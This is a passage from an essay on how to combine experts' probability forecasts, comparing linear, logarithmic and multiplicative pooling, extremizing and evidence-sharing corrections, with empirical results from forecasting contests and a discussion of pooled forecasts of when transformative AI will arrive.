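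Independence here means that once we know whether the event happens, learning one expert's evidence would not help us predict another's. The evidence of the historians Jonathan and Josie fails this condition, because they cannot both find a document if the theory is false. The formula would give their theory a probability of 52.5%, although their two documents together prove it.

For A, B and C, whose forecasts are 2%, 20% and 80%, the result depends heavily on the shared starting point.

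| Shared starting credence | What the combined evidence supports |
|---|---|
| 5% | 88.0% |
| 10% | 62.3% |
| 20% | 24.6% |
| 21.5% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 2.0% |

A higher starting credence lowers the final figure. Dietrich explains that if we raise the starting credence and keep the forecasts fixed, we are in effect assuming weaker evidence for the event. The formula agrees with the logarithmic pool only if the experts started from the logarithmic pool's own figure, 21.5%. The government would spend £30 million on preparations if the experts started from 10%, but not if they started from 20%.

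Experts often start from different credences. Dietrich takes the group's starting odds and multiplies them by the factor by which each expert's odds changed. Suppose A fell from 10% to 2%, B stayed at 20% and C rose from 50% to 80%. Their evidence multiplied their odds by about 0.18, 1 and 4, which combine to 0.73. The group still has to choose its own starting odds, and Dietrich suggests pooling the members' starting credences. This is easier than pooling their final ones because the starting credences all rest on shared information, so there is less reason to give anyone extra weight. If everyone starts from the same number, the group can safely adopt it. In this example, the logarithmic pool of 10%, 20% and 50% is 23.2%, and the evidence lowers it to 18.2%.

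This method also solves a problem that no rule based on current credences alone could solve. If a new result is four times as likely when transformative AI arrives in time as when it doesn't, it quadruples the group's odds, raising its probability from 18.2% to 47.1%, whether only C sees the result or all three experts do. If only C sees it, C's factor quadruples. If everyone sees it, it becomes part of the shared information, so it quadruples the starting odds and does not change the experts' factors. Dietrich proves that the method works in both cases exactly when the rule for pooling the starting credences is externally Bayesian, as the logarithmic pool is.

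### Treating the forecasts as data

The formula is a special case of a more general approach, supra-Bayesianism. A real or imaginary decision-maker treats the experts' forecasts as data, like thermometer readings, and updates on them by Bayes' rule. Suppose an official has a credence of 50% in an event and thinks the first expert is four times as likely to report 80% if the event will happen as if it won't. After this report, the official moves to 80%. If the second expert also reports 80%, based on separate evidence of equal strength, the official moves to 94.1%. But if the official suspects that the two experts have read mostly the same studies, the second report may be only 1.5 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The odds then rise from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, which is a credence of 85.7%. The official can also adjust these ratios to allow for an expert's habitual optimism.

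The approach is hard to carry out because the official needs a probability for every forecast an expert might make. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, count the combinations of facts and opinions to which someone interested in just two claims must assign probabilities. There are 140 if that person consults one colleague whose credences are all multiples of 25%, and more than 300,000 with two colleagues whose credences are multiples of 10%. Someone who has just met a professor from a distant university will not have any of these probabilities ready.

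The members of a group must also agree on the official's probabilities first. Dietrich points out that this may be a harder pooling problem than the one they began with.

### Multiplying the forecasts

Easwaran and colleagues therefore propose multiplicative pooling as a shortcut, which they call upco, for "updating on the credences of others". It multiplies the experts' odds without dividing by the shared starting odds, which amounts to assuming that everyone started from 50%. It gives the same answer as supra-Bayesian updating if the chance of hearing a forecast is proportional to the forecast when the event will happen, and to 100% minus the forecast when it won't. For a colleague who rounds to the nearest 10%, the chance of hearing 80% would be 8/55 if the event will happen and 2/55 if it won't, so the report is again four times as likely if the event will happen.

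Multiplicative pooling can give a group a probability outside the range of its members' probabilities, an effect that Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. They borrow an example from David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident in a dose, after allowing for a possible slip in the calculation. A colleague works out the dose separately and is 96% confident in the same answer. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although the colleague has just confirmed the calculation. Multiplying the odds raises it to 99.9%. The doctor's confidence clearly should rise, but the size of the increase depends on the two doctors not having made the same mistake, for instance by using the same misprinted table.

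The assumption that everyone started from 50% is often wrong. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends planning a beach day in Southern California, where they know it is sunny 80% of the time. If none of them has seen a weather forecast, all three will say 80%, and simply multiplying their odds would give 98.5%. Dividing the result by their shared starting odds twice, as in Dietrich's formula, brings it back to 80%.

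Another argument for multiplying concerns the order in which someone hears different opinions. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) describe a newspaper reader who sees a 30% chance that candidates X and Y will both win their elections, a 10% chance that only X will, a 20% chance that only Y will and a 40% chance that neither will. One columnist gives X an 80% chance, and another gives Y a 60% chance. After each column, the reader pools their own probability for that candidate with the columnist's, then updates their probability for the other candidate by Jeffrey conditionalization. After the column about X, for example, the reader keeps the same probability that Y will win if X wins, and the same probability that Y will win if X loses.

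| | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, column about X first | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Averaging, column about Y first | 61.0% | 62.7% |
| Multiplying, in either order | 75.9% | 72.4% |

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules that meet four conditions, only multiplication always makes the order irrelevant. The rule must treat the two opinions alike, and its result must change continuously with them. When one opinion is 50%, the result must rise with the other, and when both are 50%, the result must be 50%.

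The last condition makes 50% the neutral opinion. If two people start from 20% and both reach 50% on separate evidence, that evidence together supports 80%, so a rule that leaves them at 50% is wrong. Dividing by fixed starting odds would also make the reading order irrelevant, because each column would still multiply the reader's odds by the same amount whenever they read it. The argument is a good reason to multiply odds, but not to ignore the base rate.

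### Extremizing

Forecasting researchers usually make a rougher correction. They average the forecasts and then move the result towards 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, change an average of p into

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

This multiplies the log odds by a. With a = 2, a forecast of 80% becomes 94.1%, which is the right answer for the two experts who started from 50%.

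Errors in the forecasts are also a reason to extremize, even when the experts share the same evidence. Suppose the right forecast is 90%, or odds of 9. One forecaster reports it correctly, one reports odds four times too high and one reports odds four times too low. Their forecasts are 90%, 97.3% and 69.2%, which average only 85.5%. There is more room for error below 90% than above it, so the errors pull the average towards 50%. Multiplying the average's log odds by about 1.24 would correct this. The median and the logarithmic pool are both 90%, so they need no correction.

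Baron and colleagues were therefore surprised to find that extremizing also improved the median. They explain this by their second reason, that sensible forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information. A forecaster whose own evidence points strongly towards an event may still say only 60%, since the evidence they haven't seen might point the other way. This is reasonable for one person, but if five people who started from 50% all say 60% on separate evidence, together they have reason to be 88.4% confident. If missing information leads every forecaster to multiply their log odds by some fraction c, setting a to 1/c reverses the effect.

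Multiplicative pooling gives the factor for the ideal case. With n experts, Dietrich's formula puts the group n times as far from the shared starting point as the logarithmic pool does, measured in log-odds. Five experts with independent evidence therefore need a factor of 5, while five who have all seen the same evidence need a factor of 1. Most panels fall between these cases. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, by Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, models forecasters whose information partly overlaps.

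The direction of the correction also matters. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10% and two experts each reach 30% on separate evidence. Their combined evidence supports 62.3%. Moving the 30% average away from 50% by doubling its log odds gives 15.5%, which is lower than either forecast even though both experts' evidence favors the event. Satopää and Ungar (2015) instead move the average away from the marginal mean, which for a yes-or-no question is the base rate.

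Extremizing can also be a mistake. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were much too extreme to begin with. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) treats this opposite correction, anti-extremizing, as an option. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the worry that someone has to choose the factor. A panel with no record on similar questions has little to base that choice on. A later section covers factors fitted to past forecasts.

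### When the logarithmic pool recovers all the evidence

The logarithmic pool can combine two forecasts of 80% into 94.1% without any correction if the experts report joint probabilities for the event and their test results, rather than a probability for the event alone. Suppose each test comes out positive 80% of the time if the event will happen and 20% of the time if it won't. Both experts start from 50% and see a positive result on their own test, so both now forecast 80%. The table gives each expert's probability for every combination of event outcome and test results that at least one of them still thinks possible.

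| | First expert | Second expert | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens, both positive | 64% | 64% | 64% | 94.1% |
| Happens, only first positive | 16% | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| Happens, only second positive | 0 | 16% | 8% | 0 |
| Does not happen, both positive | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5.9% |
| Does not happen, only first positive | 16% | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| Does not happen, only second positive | 0 | 16% | 8% | 0 |

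The linear pool still gives the event 80%. The logarithmic pool removes every combination that either expert ruled out, leaving only the two in which both tests were positive. Neither expert's evidence changed the ratio between these two, so the pool keeps it at 16 to 1.

Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, prove that the logarithmic pool equals the supra-Bayesian answer if the experts start from the same probabilities, learn only true information that rules out some possibilities, and report their probabilities for all the possibilities. This holds for any non-zero weights that add up to 1. The linear pool with positive weights matches the supra-Bayesian answer only if all the experts learned the same thing. The logarithmic pool works here because of its veto, which many people count against it.

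Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, raise three objections. First, other rules also meet this criterion, including one based on harmonic means, and they disagree with the logarithmic pool in other cases. Second, if two people started from different probabilities, the logarithmic pool combines those starting probabilities as well as the evidence, but someone may want a colleague's evidence without the colleague's starting assumptions. Third, and most damaging in practice, the first expert's column has zeros wherever the first test was negative, so anyone who reads it can see that the test was positive, and it would be easier for the expert to say so.

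Experts can more easily report their opinions about an underlying chance, such as the chance that a bent coin lands heads. Suppose two people start out thinking every possible chance equally likely. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in another 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the logarithmic pool gives them the opinion of someone who saw 50 heads in 100. That opinion is centred in the right place but is as uncertain as if half the tosses had never happened. With 50 people, the pool would discard 98% of the evidence. Multiplying the two people's opinions instead uses the evidence from all 200 tosses.

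Pettigrew and Weisberg use this result to amend a different argument for the logarithmic pool. The philosopher Igor Douven simulated groups whose members toss a coin privately, update their opinions about its chance of landing heads and then pool. The most accurate groups used the logarithmic pool, but their members departed from Bayes' rule by giving a bonus to whichever hypothesis best fitted what they had just seen. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain that the logarithmic pool shrinks everyone's evidence, and that the bonus partly offsets this by exaggerating the evidence first. They recommend that each member of a group of 50 treat one toss as 50 identical tosses before pooling. Every toss then counts once, and no other method has a better expected quadratic score. In their simulations of groups of five, where there is less shrinkage to offset, the members did best with no bonus.

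### Counting evidence twice

Pettigrew and Weisberg do not recommend multiplying every time, because people who pool repeatedly will count old evidence again. In their example, two people each toss a coin, multiply their opinions, then toss and multiply again. One sees heads and then tails, and the other sees tails twice, so a quarter of the tosses are heads. After the second round, they have the opinion of someone who saw two heads in six tosses, because the first-round tosses were counted twice. The logarithmic pool keeps the proportion at a quarter, but the pooled opinion reflects only half as many tosses as they made. If the two remember the opinion they shared after the first round, they can do better by dividing the second-round product by it, which gives the opinion of someone who saw one head in four tosses.

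The same correction works for evidence that experts share from the start. In the formula, o₀ should be the odds that the shared evidence alone supports. The table shows the result for two experts who both say 80%.

| Odds supported by the shared evidence | What all the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| 1 (nothing relevant is shared) | 94.1% |
| 2 | 88.9% |
| 4 (everything is shared) | 80.0% |
| 8 | 66.7% |

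In the last row, the shared evidence alone would justify 88.9%, so each expert must have private evidence against the event.

In a group of three or more experts, some may share evidence that the others lack. Suppose three experts start from 50% and each has private evidence that doubles their odds. Two of them have also read a report that triples the odds. Multiplying their odds of 6, 6 and 2 gives 72, or 98.6%, but this counts the report twice. Counting it once gives odds of 24, or 96%. Dietrich offers two remedies. The two who have read the report can tell the third about it before the group pools its forecasts, or they can jointly state the odds that their shared evidence supports, so that the group can divide the product by those odds. The second remedy soon becomes impractical as the group grows. In the worst case, every possible subgroup shares something that nobody else knows, and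 ten experts would need to submit 1,023 separate opinions.

### Comparing reasons instead of numbers

Discussion is often the easiest way to find out which evidence the experts share. If C says that the 80% rests on unpublished test results, A and B can say whether they have seen them. Rowbottom's claim that a group's agreed quotient can draw on everything its members know depends on exchanges like this. Dietrich's formula is meant to achieve the same result without them.

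Discussion can also correct mistakes that a formula would pass on. Dietrich assumes that the group accepts each member's own judgement of how strongly their evidence supports each answer. Multiplicative pooling would therefore have used C's test results uncorrected, but B found a flaw in them during the panel's discussion.

But experts can't always explain their reasons. Easwaran and colleagues mention the story that people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex learn to do it reliably without being able to say what they look for. Two sorters examining the same chick may use different cues without knowing it, and discussion won't reveal whether they do. The group may then have only their probabilities to work with, and whoever combines these has to estimate how much their evidence overlaps, perhaps from how often the two make the same mistakes.

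A panel that has discussed its evidence thoroughly should not multiply its members' odds afterwards. A, B and C ended their discussion at 25%, 42% and 56% because they weighed the same evidence differently. Multiplying their odds would count that evidence three times and give a probability of 23.5%, which is lower than any of their forecasts.

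## Which method has forecast best

Experts who cannot tell how much their evidence overlaps can look at how accurate each pooling rule has been on earlier questions. Researchers have compared the rules on football games, geopolitical events and questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus. The differences in accuracy between rules have usually been small, and often smaller than the difference between good and average forecasters.

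### Two thousand football forecasters

*Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2005) compared linear and logarithmic pools with two betting markets on 210 National Football League games from the autumn of 2003. The pooled forecasts came from 1,966 people in a free online contest that used the quadratic score. Of the two markets, TradeSports used real money and NewsFutures used play money. All the forecasts date from noon on the day of the game. Lower figures are better, except in the last column.

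| | Quadratic penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Average distance from the outcome | Winners picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsFutures | 0.211 | 0.614 | 0.425 | 142 |
| TradeSports | 0.212 | 0.612 | 0.428 | 137 |
| Linear pool | 0.217 | 0.626 | 0.429 | 144 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.225 | 0.655 | 0.402 | 144 |

Someone who gave every team a 50% chance would have had penalties of 0.25 and 0.693. None of the differences between the four methods is statistically significant. The logarithmic pool has the smallest average distance from the outcome, but that measure isn't a proper score because it rewards exaggeration.

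The logarithmic pool's forecasts were closer to 0% or 100%, which reduced its penalty when the favourite won and increased it when the favourite lost. Favourites won 68.6% of these games. At that rate, if the linear pool always gave the favourite 70% and the logarithmic pool 78%, their average quadratic penalties would be 0.216 and 0.224, close to the real ones. The logarithmic pool did better on the median game, with a penalty of 0.117 against 0.158, but did worse on average because of its larger penalties on upsets.

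Some of this boldness came from the weaker contestants, who were more likely to answer 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues changed those answers to 1% and 99% so that no one person could force the logarithmic pool to 0 or 1. Even so, that pool's proper scores got worse once it included more than about 500 people, while the linear pool's stayed level. Weighting people by their past scores made little difference to either pool.

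Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had earlier found that NewsFutures was significantly more accurate than the same contest's own average forecast, which counted every missing forecast as 50%. When Chen and colleagues left out the missing forecasts, the market's advantage was no longer significant.

The two pools picked the same number of winners, so counting correct picks does not show which is better. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) make the same point with simulated questions in *Every pooling rule has its world*. The rules they consider combine reports of 30% and 80% into forecasts ranging from 55% to 86%, all of which count as a "yes".

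### Fitted extremizing factors

The best-known evidence for extremizing comes from geopolitics. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a rule that extremizes the logarithmic pool by a fitted factor, using forecasts by more than 1,300 experts on 69 events. *Aggregating forecasts*, a blog post on this work, reports that the rule had a better quadratic score than the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and a transformed version of the linear pool. The post puts the best factor between 1.16 and 3.92.

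For A, B and C, a factor of 1.16 lowers the logarithmic pool from 21.5% to 18.2%, while a factor of 3.92 lowers it to 0.6%. Satopää and colleagues also fitted the factor to the data at hand, so some of the rule's success may come from hindsight.

The Good Judgment Project, which won the American intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015, fitted its factors on earlier seasons and used them on new questions. In the last season, the factors were 1.32 for teams of elite forecasters and 1.5 for ordinary teams (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd prediction systems*). If the government used these factors, the 34% average of A, B and C would fall to 29.4% or 27.0%, and the government would not spend £30 million on preparations that it would have bought at 34%.

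The tournament's scoring may have flattered extremizing. It averaged each forecast's penalty over the days a question stayed open, and *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that such a score need not be proper. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance after that. A forecaster reports x during the first half. If the event happens, the question closes and the average penalty is (1 − x)². If it doesn't, the forecaster reports 0 for the second half, which halves the average penalty to x²/2. The expected penalty is therefore

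0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4 × x²/2.

The expected penalty is lowest when x = 75%, where it is 0.150, compared with 0.168 for the honest report of 60%. Under the ordinary quadratic score, the honest report has the lower expected penalty, 0.240 compared with 0.2625 for a report of 75%.

But this can't fully explain the gains from extremizing. If the event's chance is 10% instead of 60%, the same arithmetic makes 18% the best report, which is closer to 50% than the true chance is. The distortion pushes forecasts up, so it favours extremizing only for likely events.

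### Tests on Metaculus questions

Neyman and Roughgarden cite Satopää and colleagues and a 2021 piece by Sevilla as evidence that logarithmic pooling does very well on real data. The Metaculus evidence covers 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. The table gives average penalties with and without extra weight for people who had recently updated their forecasts.

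| | Quadratic, weighted | Logarithmic, weighted | Quadratic, unweighted | Logarithmic, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The logarithmic pool beat the linear pool and the median in every column, the reverse of the football result. But weighting forecasts by recency improved every rule more than switching from linear to logarithmic pooling did. Metaculus's own algorithm, which also used forecasters' track records, did better than all of these, scoring 0.110 and 0.359. But it covered only 722 of the questions, and its lead had faded on the more recent ones.

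The logarithmic pool may have scored better only because the crowd was underconfident. Its forecasts are usually further from 50% than the linear pool's, which improves its score when forecasters are underconfident. A fairer comparison extremizes each pool by the factor that gives it the best score. On the Metaculus data, the two pools then had the same quadratic score, and the logarithmic pool had a slightly better logarithmic score. This is still weak evidence, because both factors were chosen using the same questions that were used to judge the pools.

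The geometric mean of the probabilities for "yes", without rescaling, had lower weighted penalties (0.114 and 0.368) than the plain logarithmic pool. Nobody could bet by this rule, since its probabilities for "yes" and "no" don't add up to 1. It seems to have scored best because Metaculus users overestimate the chance that interesting things will happen, and skipping the rescaling lowers every forecast. A rule that scores well by offsetting one crowd's bias would do badly with a crowd that had the opposite bias.

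The extremizing factor is the most disputed part of these tests. A factor of 2.5 made the logarithmic score clearly worse. A factor of 1.5 then scored best on recent questions, but critics replied that some factor will always look good in hindsight unless the crowd was perfectly calibrated. Metaculus measured its users as 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% since, so the old correction might now make forecasts worse. A tougher test used the factor that had worked best on the previous 100 questions to adjust forecasts on later ones. Over about 200 questions, this method scored almost the same as the plain logarithmic pool and the median.

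*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tested a formula by Neyman that bases the extremizing factor on the number of forecasters. With 50% as the starting point, the formula beat all the simple rules and narrowly beat Metaculus's own algorithm on the logarithmic score. This is the most encouraging Metaculus result for extremizing, because the factor was not fitted to the outcomes.

### Better forecasters, or a better rule?

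In the last season of the intelligence agencies' tournament, Atanasov and colleagues compared four crowds on the same 136 questions. Two were elite crowds of people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. One elite crowd and one ordinary crowd traded in markets. The other two worked in teams whose members submitted probabilities, which a formula then pooled. The penalties below are on a scale from 0 to 2 because this version of the quadratic score counts the error on both outcomes.

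| | Elite | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |
| Pooled team forecasts | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |

The elite crowds' penalties were about 21% lower than those of the ordinary crowds, which were three times as large. The difference between markets and pooled forecasts was not significant. The pooling formula used only recent forecasts, gave the most accurate person in the ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of the median person, and extremized the result. Even so, a plain average of the elite teams' forecasts had a 15% lower penalty than the full formula applied to the ordinary teams' forecasts.

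The comparison of markets with teams is weaker for the elite crowds, because many of their members chose which system to join or stayed in the one they knew. Ordinary forecasters were assigned mostly at random, and the gap between markets and teams was small for them too.

In earlier seasons, pooled forecasts beat markets that matched traders with one another. Later markets used Hanson's market scoring rule, in which an automated dealer always quotes a price. Atanasov and colleagues ran both kinds of market side by side on 147 questions, with more than 1,300 traders. The market with the automated dealer was more accurate, especially on questions that few people traded. Thin trading may therefore partly explain why the earlier markets did worse than pooled forecasts.

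Track records look more useful in the tournament than in the football contest, where weighting by past scores did not help. The football contestants had at most one season of past results and could all read the same coverage of the teams. Chen and colleagues also tried only one way of turning scores into weights. Some of the tournament's forecasters had track records going back years, on questions where effort and skill may vary more.

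### Groups that discuss their forecasts

None of these experiments tests an agreed betting quotient, though the elite teams come closest. Each had 12 to 16 members who could share information and arguments, and their pooled forecasts had the lowest penalty in the table. But the members didn't have to agree on a number. After talking, they submitted separate forecasts, which the formula combined. This is more like A, B and C's fallback of averaging their final credences than their agreed 40%. The members were also chosen because they forecast well, so we can't tell from their scores how much the talking contributed.

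Elite teams also outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Part of the gap may be due to the method, because the analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market and the teams' from a pooling formula.

The Delphi technique, in which experts exchange opinions over several rounds, is another way to approach a common answer. Chen and colleagues could not include such methods because their contestants submitted forecasts without organised discussion. They also point out that a group may never converge, and that a second group might reach a different result.

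The most favourable evidence for agreement comes from general-knowledge questions rather than forecasts. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) had small groups agree on numerical answers to such questions, and the average of a few groups' answers beat the average of a much larger crowd. Because the answers were already known, a member who remembered a relevant fact could settle the matter for the group. A persuasive member can more easily be wrong when forecasting uncertain events. In other experiments on social influence, discussion sometimes spread useful information and sometimes led people to follow the crowd or withhold what they knew.

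There is little direct evidence for Rowbottom's method. His claim that discussion lets people correct one another's mistakes is plausible and consistent with the evidence from the elite teams. But a proper test would give the same groups the same questions and compare the probability each group agrees on with a pool of its members' separate final forecasts.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026), in *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, ran a much broader test. They invited research teams to submit their own pooling algorithms, and 129 teams sent in 516. Over six months, the researchers applied every algorithm to forecasts by 1,182 people on economics, politics, climate and sport. They had registered their plan in advance, which guards against the usual problem of people publishing whichever rule happened to win.

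The number of algorithms that significantly beat the mean and the median varied by subject, and the gains were largest in politics and climate. Algorithms that did well early were also more likely to keep doing well in those two subjects than in economics or sport. The teams overestimated how well their own algorithms and other people's would perform.

König-Kersting and colleagues then looked for features that the best algorithms shared. The only consistent one was the use of known outcomes, usually to measure forecasters' past errors or to train a model, and it was associated with greater accuracy only in politics and climate. They note that this contrasts with earlier evidence favouring certain ways of weighting forecasters. Those methods may have worked for the crowds in the earlier studies, but they have not reliably improved forecasts in every setting.

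Language models now forecast in these contests too. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Metaculus bot running Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 23rd of 539 in a contest in autumn 2025, and one running Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Many of the human entrants answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, the Claude bot also placed 33rd. In every comparison up to then, a team of professional forecasters had beaten a team of bots. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these contests, so the results are better evidence about those bots than about current models.

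It is less clear how best to pool the models' own forecasts. When models estimated weights and prices from pictures, combining answers from different models worked best, and adding random variation to one model's answers brought no significant benefit. This is probably because one model tends to repeat its mistakes, the same problem that arises when experts share evidence. But these were estimates of quantities, not probabilities of future events.

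ForecastBench, a public benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024 while newer systems answer different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the comparison, but the objection is fair. It also applies to any comparison of pooling rules scored on different sets of questions, such as the football and Metaculus figures above.

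### Short questions and long ones

The football forecasts resolved within hours. Across the four seasons of the geopolitical tournament, the median question lasted 82 days, and forecasters learned from their scores. Someone forecasting transformative AI by the end of 2035 gets no such feedback for years. Learning from past errors was the one feature that helped in the test of 516 algorithms, but here an algorithm has no past errors to learn from. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) divides pooling methods into those that suit any crowd and those that need records of past performance. A panel on a new question is mostly limited to the first kind.

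A, B and C could borrow an extremizing factor from another crowd, but the right factor depends on how much evidence a crowd's members share and how much they exaggerate. Tammet and colleagues show that the ideal factor for two experts with independent evidence is 2, but falls to 2/k if both exaggerate their log odds k times. If they exaggerate twofold, the factor is 1 and the plain logarithmic pool is exactly right. The tournament's factor of 1.5 may therefore be too high or too low for A, B and C if they differ from its forecasters in either respect.

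Even a panel with good records would need many resolved questions to choose between the pools. If three experts say 2%, 20% and 80% on each of many separate questions, and such events happen 34% of the time, the linear pool is exactly right and the logarithmic pool is 12.5 percentage points too low. The logarithmic pool's average quadratic penalty is higher by only 0.016, the square of that gap. On a single question, the difference between the two penalties has a standard deviation of about 0.12. It therefore takes roughly 230 independent questions for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

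Most panels disagree less than this. If ten people's forecasts lie mostly between 10% and 90%, the two pools are usually within 3 points of each other. Detecting a 3-point gap at the same event rate would take about 4,000 questions. This may be why the two pools performed about equally well in David Seaver's 1978 experiment, which used 11 groups of four people and 100 general-knowledge questions. The choice of pool matters most when experts disagree as widely as A, B and C do, and no panel has hundreds of resolved questions about transformative AI on which its members disagreed that much.

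## Pooled forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

Several groups publish estimates of when transformative AI, or something like it, will arrive. Most forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The groups differ in their definitions, choice of forecasters and pooling rules.

### Estimates in late 2026

The table gives figures from four groups. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the Metaculus figures, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The last row comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Adamczewski (2024) reanalyses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

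| | Date | What has to arrive | Pooling method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AI that passes four tests, one of them in robotics | Average of the site's forecasters | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost | Medians | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 |
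| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Automated researchers that an AI company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | None | Every author thinks 2027 likely |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Average probability at each date | 50% by 2047 for tasks, by 2116 for occupations |

Two of these estimates are conditional. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, or more exactly on most of the panel agreeing by then that it exists. The experts' conditional probabilities are 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80%, the probability of the condition, gives 20%, 40% and 60%, so the unconditional probability doesn't reach 50% until the late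 2050s. This date is rough, because the product of two medians may not match any expert's opinion.

The same survey includes a question closer to transformative AI, for which the institute reports averages instead of medians. The experts give an average 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. That is well above their median of 20% for AGI by 2039, although matching agriculture sounds like the higher standard. Part of the gap may come from the pooling rule, since a few high answers raise an average but not a median.

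The AI Futures Project reports a range of 35% to 65% for the probability that AI that could automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and doesn't combine its authors' forecasts. A reader who wants one number has to choose a pooling rule, though the equally weighted linear and logarithmic pools of the two endpoints are both 50%.

Such estimates go out of date quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

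### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

A complete forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is a curve showing, for each year, the probability that it will have arrived by then. Adamczewski distinguishes two ways to combine such curves. The vertical method takes one year at a time and pools the experts' probabilities. The horizontal method takes one probability at a time, such as 50%, and pools the years in which the experts' curves reach it.

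Suppose expert G thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2027 to 2037, and expert H thinks the same about 2040 to 2080.

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 |
| H | 2044 | 2060 | 2076 |
| Average of the probabilities | 2029 | 2037 to 2040 | 2072 |
| Average of the dates | 2036 | 2046 | 2056 |

G is certain that the AI will arrive by 2037 and H is certain that it won't arrive before 2040, so the linear pool gives a 50% probability of arrival by any date between the two. Any of those dates is a median of the pool. The average of G's and H's medians is 2046, by which time the pooled probability has reached 57.5%.

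The two methods differ even more in how uncertain they make the group appear. The middle 80% of the linear pool covers 43 years, while that of the averaged dates covers only 20. Suppose a government is considering preparations that will take until the start of 2033. G gives a 60% chance that the AI will arrive before then, and H gives none, so the linear pool is 30%. The earliest averaged date is in the middle of 2033, which implies that the preparations will certainly be ready in time, although G thinks they will probably be late.

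Averaging dates works well when two people estimate the same thing with small errors, because opposite errors can cancel. G and H have no possible year in common, so at least one of them has misunderstood something important. The linear pool treats both ranges of years as possible, so it is the safer guide for a government that has to plan for either.

The logarithmic pool fails completely here. Until 2037, H's probability of 0% makes the pool 0%. From 2037 to 2040 the pool is undefined, because H's probability is still 0% while G's is 100%. After 2040, G's 100% makes the pool 100%. Pooling over separate periods, as E and F did, wouldn't help, because every period has a probability of zero from G, H or both.

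Another problem with averaging dates is that nothing limits how late an answer can be. Researchers in the 2023 survey estimated how many years it would take for the chance of machines doing every task to reach 50%. The median answer was 20 years and the average was 1,310. For machines doing every occupation, the median was 70 years and the average was about 784,000. An expert who thinks transformative AI may never arrive might not have a date by which they think it has a 90% chance of arriving.

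The median avoids these problems and gives the same curve whether we pool the experts' probabilities for each year or their dates for each probability. An expert's probability for 2050 is at least 50% exactly when their 50% date is 2050 or earlier, so the same experts fall on each side by either measure. With an even number of experts, the two curves can differ slightly, depending on how we split the middle pair.

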